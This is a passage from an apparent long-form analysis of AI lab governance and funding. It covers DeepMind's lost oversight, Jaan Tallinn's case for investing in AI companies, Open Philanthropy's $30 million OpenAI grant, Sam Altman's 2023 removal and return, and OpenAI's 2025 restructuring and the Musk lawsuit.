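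DeepMind's outside oversight had gone wrong much earlier. Hassabis invited Musk to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a counterweight to Google. Mallaby describes Hassabis as angry that they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

Google also took over DeepMind's health division in November 2018. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts or services, and DeepMind insisted that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. It gave the hospitals three days' notice. Mike Bracken had already quit the division's independent review panel because he thought it was largely window-dressing. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, disagreed, pointing out that its members could speak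 publicly about what they found.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, something like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AGI. Google ended the talks in 2021. In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI group, and Google DeepMind said the merger would speed up progress towards more capable systems as well as help develop them safely. Hassabis ran the combined group until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google called this an expanded role, but three engineers quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) thought it meant Google was absorbing the lab. By then DeepMind no longer had an oversight committee, according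 to the Substack *Book Review*.

### Did worried investors displace indifferent ones?

Tallinn's case for investing in companies he feared has three steps:

1. Somebody will fund the company anyway, so a worried investor's money does little to speed up AGI.
2. The worried investor takes a place that an indifferent one would have had, and can use it to argue for caution.
3. If the company succeeds, the investor can spend the profits on safety work.

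The first step doesn't fit DeepMind well in 2010, when hardly anyone would fund it. If Thiel had refused, Hassabis might have started much later or given up. But Tallinn and Musk invested after that, and by early 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the whole company. Someone else would almost certainly have bought Tallinn's 1% eventually.

The third round is harder to judge. DeepMind was so short of cash that a few million dollars may have mattered more than the size of the stake suggests. If the round was falling short, a worried investor's money added to the total instead of replacing someone else's. But lack of money pushed Hassabis towards Google, and not long after the sale DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff. If the worried investors had stayed away in 2013, he might have sold sooner, and DeepMind might have grown faster.

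The second step conflicts with the first, because a company that can easily replace an investor has little reason to do what that investor asks. Tallinn had known Hassabis since about 2011 and may have influenced him in private, but according to accounts of the sale, the safety conditions came from DeepMind's founders, and Suleyman was the keenest on an ethics and safety board. In 2018, when he was giving almost entirely to nonprofits in the field, Tallinn offered his own reason to doubt that investors could make a company safe. He argued that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world has to sacrifice some of one to get more of the other.

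Musk had more access than most shareholders, and he used it in ways that probably sped up the race. His boast to Page may have led Google to DeepMind, and he went from a safety meeting to helping start a competitor. Hassabis had hoped that DeepMind could build a comfortable lead, stop, and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that this became impossible once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, were close behind. Musk might have founded a rival without ever owning a share in DeepMind, but his investment didn't make the company's plan easier to carry out.

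The third step is more plausible, though the sums were small. At a price of $650 million, a 1% stake in DeepMind was worth about $6.5 million before tax and before subtracting what Tallinn had originally paid. That could have funded both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute for about three years at their budgets around that time. Tallinn did support both institutes, as Kahn notes, and he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. But he also had his Skype money, so he could have given a good deal without DeepMind. DeepMind was soon spending 40 times as much as the $6.5 million on staff each year. Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson, but nothing obliged them to spend any of it on safety.

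### Tallinn's verdict in 2023

Tallinn came to think his strategy had failed because the people he had backed wouldn't act on their fears. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic and other AI companies Tallinn had funded didn't sign it. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor the following month, complaining that people who were concerned in private avoided any public step to address the problem. He had led Anthropic's first funding round two years earlier and still thought it the most safety-conscious of the companies he knew, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train a model.

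Tallinn had invested in the companies and had good relations with their leaders, but this didn't give him enough influence to get a signature on a letter.

### What if every worried investor reasons this way?

In a 2025 exchange with critics, mostly about Anthropic, Tallinn nevertheless defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have invested if he hadn't. He added that his fortune grows when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety donations matter most. But he acknowledged that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if AGI comes very soon, he may not get the money out in time to use it.

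Tallinn also accepted one of the objections as fair. Each worried investor can truthfully say that the company doesn't need their money, but the investors may still make a difference together. Suppose a company wants $100 million. Indifferent investors offer $80 million, and ten worried ones offer $5 million each, for a total of $130 million. If any one of the ten drops out, the company still has more than enough, but if all ten do, it is $20 million short. An investor who expects the others to reason the same way should therefore ask what happens if they all invest, as well as what happens if one of them does. Tallinn noticed that his own policy resembled those of Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute.

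Tallinn put this in terms of functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who thinks as they do. Wei Dai doubted that the theory applies to people, because human decisions depend on too many personal differences to be correlated in this way. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought would raise the risk, or become biased in its favour.

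The objection is weak in DeepMind's case, because the worried investors had small stakes and several rich buyers were waiting. It is stronger for a company that needs such investors' approval as well as their money. One critic argued that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help another AGI company start, since Anthropic might have lost much of its support without them. Tallinn thought having investors known for their concern about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. He did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, but he said he didn't know whether his money had done more good than harm at these companies.

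He remained unsure in the 2026 Manifold interview, where he said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere" and that people working on AI safety can be fairly confident of having an effect without knowing whether it will be good or bad. He said he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He had declined a seat on Anthropic's board to avoid a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and as the board grew, each stakeholder had less of a say. He was encouraged that Anthropic had held back the release of its most capable model that spring, but he had no direct part in the decision. He thought a company that slowed down alone would mostly just drop out of the race. He had tried to persuade legislators to regulate all AI companies, but had made little progress under the current US administration and was turning to building public demand for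 rules instead.

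## OpenAI: from donations to Microsoft's billions

DeepMind's founders ran short of money and sold their company to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that they set up another laboratory to build the first general AI. That July they had dinner with Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, and others. The group discussed whether a new project could compete with DeepMind, according to the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed after Musk sued it. Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

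OpenAI (2015) argued in its launch announcement that researchers who didn't have to earn a return could concentrate on what was good for humanity. Human-level AI might do enormous good or damage, so the founders wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They also wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI, according to the judge's summary of the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology. Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be a better structure.

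The founders promised to encourage publication and share any patents, but they didn't mean to be open for ever. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk agreed.

### A billion dollars promised, $133 million given

OpenAI named nine donors at its launch, including Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud computing business, and said they had committed $1 billion in total. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide, according to OpenAI (2024), which published the emails.

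From 2016 to 2020 OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations, or 13% of the pledge. OpenAI (2025) took the donation total from its tax filings for a court motion. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OpenAI said in 2024 that he had given less than $45 million, and the judge put the amount at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space. The judge's figure is probably the best, since she listed it among the facts that neither side disputed.

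The launch announcement warned that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years, so a slow start didn't break any promise. But OpenAI didn't already have the money, although Fortune (2019) described it as an endowment. Brockman's notes of a November 2017 conversation, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website hadn't contributed.

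Many of these details are public only because Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026), so it never decided whether he was right.

### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years to spend as it liked. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy received no equity, but Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

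Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but its case for the grant rested on influence. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Work on AI risk matters most if transformative AI arrives within 20 years.
2. If it does, OpenAI will probably be extremely important, with far more influence than groups that work only on reducing risk.
3. A funder who is already close to OpenAI will be able to affect how it handles safety, and will understand events better as they happen.

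Open Philanthropy thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly combined top researchers, leading work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. Google owned DeepMind, so a donor was unlikely to get a board seat there. Open Philanthropy also expected a partnership with OpenAI to make safety research more respectable and to improve the career prospects of people who wanted to do it.

Open Philanthropy had one substantive disagreement with OpenAI, over how widely AI should be distributed. OpenAI's launch announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might be dangerous, because laboratories might need to keep some discoveries secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had acknowledged this, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.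 It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". In its published reasoning, it did not discuss that $30 million might help OpenAI build AGI sooner.

People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. But its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates was based largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, which would get the money. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups, which reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

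The grant was large by the standards of the field. That October, MIRI, which worked only on risk, got an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) found that all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined came to less than this one. He reasoned that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing.

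Hoffman was probably right about the value of the backing, but the money mattered too. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was equal to 3% of the $1 billion pledged, but nearly a quarter of what donors actually gave up to 2020. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so a yearly payment of $10 million would have covered roughly a third of its budget. Open Philanthropy had said it was comfortable with its share of the funding because OpenAI had other significant sources. Later that year Musk, the largest of them, stopped his quarterly donations.

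### Why donations weren't enough

In early 2017 OpenAI's founders began to calculate how much computing power AGI might take, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. One reason was their work on the video game Dota 2, where a general learning algorithm kept playing better as they gave it more computing power. Later language models also improved with more computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much to train as GPT-1 had in 2018. OpenAI paid market rates for servers. Fortune pointed out that many corporate laboratories didn't, because they belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses. OpenAI also had to compete with those companies for a small number of expensive researchers.

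Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. He wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its shares and control its board at the start. Sutskever objected that this could let Musk become a dictator over AGI, the outcome OpenAI existed to prevent. Musk then proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI. When the others refused, he left the board in February 2018. Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations while Musk was withholding his donations.

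OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The main donors that year included Good Ventures and Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

Some of the founders also wanted to get rich. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and that November he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". In its 2026 reply OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the notes selectively, and published longer extracts in which the founders considered staying with a nonprofit if it could raise enough. Whatever their motives, the founders' estimates of the cost were realistic. Altman told a conference in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any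 nonprofit had ever raised, as Vanian (2019) reported. OpenAI went on to raise and spend far more than its donors had given.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had formed a company called OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn profits up to a limit. Anything above the limit would go to the original nonprofit. For the first investors, OpenAI (2019) set the limit at 100 times the amount invested:

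investor keeps = the smaller of (investor's share of the profits) and (100 × amount invested)

In TechCrunch's example, the return on a $10 million investment is capped at $1 billion. The investor would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits, but only $1 billion of a $1.5 billion share, with the other $500 million going to the nonprofit. A cap this high matters only if the company is an extraordinary success. DeepMind's first investors made about 50 times their money, so a cap of 100 times would not have cost them anything. An OpenAI representative testified that the overall cap was more than $250 billion, which investors would have to receive before the nonprofit got its share.

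The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees acknowledged in writing that the mission came first, even if that lost them money. Karnofsky was one of eight directors when OpenAI announced the arrangement, and one of five who didn't work there.

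But OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit could give orders, but the employees who would carry them out now had a financial interest in the company's growth.

### Microsoft's $13 billion

Microsoft had given OpenAI cheap computing since 2016 in return for being named as a sponsor. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather machine learning talent in an open project so that OpenAI could build a closed business on top of it. Open Philanthropy, at least, almost certainly knew about the change, because Karnofsky sat on the board that approved the new company.

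Microsoft invested three times over the next five years, each time with its own cap. The judge's order gives the amounts:

| Date | Invested | Most that Microsoft could receive | Cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

OpenAI had said the multiples would fall as investing in it became less risky, and they did. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The three limits add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for that same return. The last cap was also due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, which would double it about every four years, so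 a patient investor might never reach it.

Microsoft got a share of the profits, and in 2019 it also became OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing, agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and got the exclusive right to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. When Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, Musk complained that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Microsoft's $10 billion investment came within three months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By then Microsoft had invested almost 100 times the total donated to OpenAI up to 2020, and more than 400 times what Open Philanthropy had given.

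### Who left in 2020 and 2021

Dario Amodei, by then OpenAI's head of research, left at the end of 2020. Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left at about the same time, and the group founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei has said they wanted to pursue their own idea of how to develop AI safely, with people they trusted, because arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive. He has denied that they left over the Microsoft deal. Christiano left in January 2021 and said he wanted to do more theoretical work on alignment. OpenAI has made some departing employees promise not to criticise it, so such public explanations may be incomplete.

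Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman.

### Three questions Open Philanthropy set itself

In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed three questions for judging the grant. One was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking. OpenAI did do safety research in these years. Amodei and Christiano, for example, helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. But both men worked there before the grant, so it wasn't the reason OpenAI hired them. Karnofsky was on the board to argue for rules like the limits on directors with a financial stake, but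 his co-directors had their own reasons to want those limits after the fight with Musk. A director's influence is mostly private, so outsiders can't tell what Karnofsky changed.

Open Philanthropy also predicted that OpenAI would remain one of the few leading AI groups, at a time when many people would have expected Google alone to lead. OpenAI did remain one, and by early 2023 it was the best known of them.

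Open Philanthropy also asked how well its views matched those of OpenAI's leaders. They had moved closer on secrecy, since OpenAI no longer gave away its best models, though it now also had a commercial reason to keep them. Overall, however, the match had worsened. The researchers Open Philanthropy knew best had chosen to compete with OpenAI rather than keep working under its leaders, and Karnofsky no longer had a board seat from which to press his views.

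OpenAI became as important as Open Philanthropy expected, but Open Philanthropy's influence there faded just as it began to matter more. The published terms of the grant don't mention a right to choose Karnofsky's successor on the board. His seat was still cheap by later standards, since Microsoft invested $13 billion without getting a vote on the nonprofit's board.

### Did the grant speed up the race?

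Critics worry more about the effect of Open Philanthropy's approval than about its money. When the largest funder of AI safety took a seat on OpenAI's board, people who feared AGI had a reason to see OpenAI as a good place to work and perhaps to criticise it less. Some who joined worked on safety, and others made the models more capable. Several years' work by a few dozen excellent researchers could easily be worth more than $30 million, so if the grant attracted even some of them, this may have been its largest effect. That effect might have been good if they made OpenAI more careful, but bad if they mainly helped it produce GPT-3 and ChatGPT sooner.

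Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a force for harm, and guessed that without it another company would have done similar work with less interest in the risks. He also valued having had a part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said he was less keen than most newcomers to the subject on picking a favourite developer and "helping them race ahead". The grant was meant to steer OpenAI rather than speed it up, but OpenAI could still spend the money on faster development.

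An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the size of these effects. Suppose that AGI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, that OpenAI has a one in three chance of building it first, and that Karnofsky's influence would make a system built by OpenAI 5% less dangerous. The grant then lowers the risk by:

0.02 × 1/3 × 0.05 = about 0.033 percentage points

Suppose also that each month of lost preparation raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The grant would then do more good than harm only if it brought AGI forward by less than about three months. Nobody can measure any of these numbers, including the number of months.

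The evidence about OpenAI's finances doesn't settle the matter either. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes, partly while working out what to tell Musk, that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". If he was right, the grant did little to speed up research. But Altman testified in 2026 that after Musk stopped paying, OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with very little cash in reserve.

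If Altman's memory is accurate, the grant could still have either sped up or slowed the commercial race. With less money, OpenAI might have run fewer experiments, produced less impressive results and found it harder to interest Microsoft. Or it might have turned to investors sooner, since its founders had been discussing a for-profit company since 2017, in which case the grant delayed the race a little. The grant did not create OpenAI, which had already been running for more than a year.

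## Sam Altman's removal and OpenAI's conversion

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company the nonprofit controlled, but the capped-profit structure gave investors no vote on who ran it. The episode tested whether a charity's directors could overrule people with money at stake, but the directors handled it so badly that the result is hard to interpret.

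### The board's duty and its members

A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he considers choosing and judging the chief executive among a board's most important jobs, and that he thinks directors may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its directors had to protect the value of Microsoft's stake only so far as that served the mission.

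The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. These three held no shares in OpenAI. They and Sutskever voted to remove Altman, and also removed Brockman as chairman.

Four votes would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd later left for separate reasons. In an October 2025 deposition, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

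Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable role in effective altruism. Toner and McCauley had only two of the board's six votes, so they could not have removed anyone by themselves.

### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) said on Friday that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay as an employee, but he resigned the same day. McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

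OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the actual circumstances weren't like that.

Over the weekend the board also talked to Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't object, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Murati was also trying to bring him back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to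 resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and told OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. By that evening 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed it. He explained at the trial that he was trying to save the company from destruction, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

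Many employees also had a large financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI was arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. At that price a stake of one hundredth of one percent was worth $8.6 million, but it might have been worth very little if OpenAI fell apart. The planned sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat to leave for Microsoft, since those who left might lose the chance to sell. The number of signatures doesn't show how much of the revolt was due to money, loyalty or pressure from colleagues.

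The board gave in late on Tuesday and agreed to Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his terms for returning, which the lawyer said included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

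### Candour, safety or ideology

People who took part in these events, and people who watched them, have explained the dismissal in three main ways.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled the board and managed people badly | Testimony from three directors and Murati; a law firm's finding that trust had broken down | Altman denies any intent to deceive; Sutskever hadn't checked much of his evidence |
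| The directors feared for safety | McCauley's worry about weak oversight as the stakes rose; a dispute over one model's safety review | The law firm found that concern about product safety didn't cause the dismissal |
| Effective altruists wanted to stop OpenAI or hand it to a rival | Two directors' ties to the movement; the merger talks with Anthropic | Sutskever helped start the process and opposed the merger |

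The evidence is strongest for the first. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that no single incident led to the decision. She described a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Murati had helped bring Altman back, but she testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he hadn't been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings.

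These accounts are not fully independent, because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He admitted that he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In a summary published by OpenAI, the firm blamed the removal on a breakdown in trust and found that the old board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe products, the speed of development or the company's finances. The new directors owed their seats to Altman's return, so the findings in his favour call for caution. The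 same fact makes the finding that the old board gave its real reasons more credible.

Safety was probably one reason the directors cared so much about candour. A board can't oversee the risks of a technology if it can't believe what the chief executive tells it. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit was exercising real oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, said no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was asked to assume that the allegation was true, and Sutskever, who had made a similar claim in his memo, testified that he didn't know whether the review had happened.

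Those who blame ideology point out that Toner published an article in October 2023 criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. He also recalled that she was the director most in favour of the merger. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denies arranging the call with Anthropic and disputes his memory that the other directors supported a merger. The talks were very short and began after Altman had gone, so they are weak evidence of why the board removed him. Toner's belief that OpenAI's collapse could serve its mission may have made her more willing to risk removing him, but it doesn't explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo voted as she did.

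Toner and McCauley stood by their account after the review. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), they wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### What the attorneys general required in 2025

The next year OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the request rested on "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had dropped that plan under pressure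 from both attorneys general. Instead, it would turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would still control.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Jennings obtained before she agreed not to object:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
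- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can demand extra precautions or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but not be a member of it.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who don't sit on the company's board.
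- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in governance.

Bonta also obtained commitments on safety and oversight (the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments*, 2025) and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed. Weissman's objection also applies to the new arrangement, since most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes the foundation unlikely to overrule the company often. The safety committee is the part of the arrangement most clearly designed to block the company's decisions.

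### What the charity gave up

The foundation received about 26% of the company and rights to further shares. Microsoft got about 27% but no power to appoint the board. The conversion also removed the old limit on investors' profits, above which everything would have gone to the nonprofit.

A simplified comparison shows who gains. Suppose that the old limits added up to $250 billion, the minimum that an OpenAI representative gave in testimony, and that investors had to receive all of it first. Then:

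charity's share under the old rules = total profits − $250 billion, or nothing if profits are lower

charity's share under the new rules = 0.26 × total profits

| Total profits paid out over time | Charity's share, old rules | Charity's share, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
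| $5 trillion | $4,750 billion | $1,300 billion |

The real limits were higher, because more investors had joined and Microsoft's cap was due to grow. If the limits totaled $1 trillion, the charity would do better under the new rules until profits passed about $1.35 trillion. The comparison also leaves out the foundation's rights to further shares. Even so, the charity gave up the most in the event that AGI produces enormous wealth, which is the case OpenAI's founders had in mind when they set the limits.

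OpenAI could answer that there might have been far less profit to divide without the conversion. SoftBank, the Japanese group leading a $40 billion investment in 2025, had the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The charity also now has shares it can eventually sell, instead of a claim on profits that might never have come.

Schizer testified that the charity had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. Jennings, however, had hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the 2025 deal. When OpenAI's lawyer put the charity's stake at $200 billion and asked whether lack of money kept it from pursuing any part of its mission, Schizer replied that the charity could have had more.

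### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and to make OpenAI's leaders pay its charitable arm. The nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

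Musk's claims that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves failed because he missed the deadline for filing them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. The verdict left the conversion in place but did not settle whether it was fair to the charity.

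### What the foundation has spent

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with an interest in OpenAI valued at $167 billion. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 it held, though it had held the shares for only two months.

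In March 2026 the foundation set a goal of spending at least $1 billion over the next year. Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that this included early spending from an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". A billion dollars is 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so the requirement doesn't apply to it.

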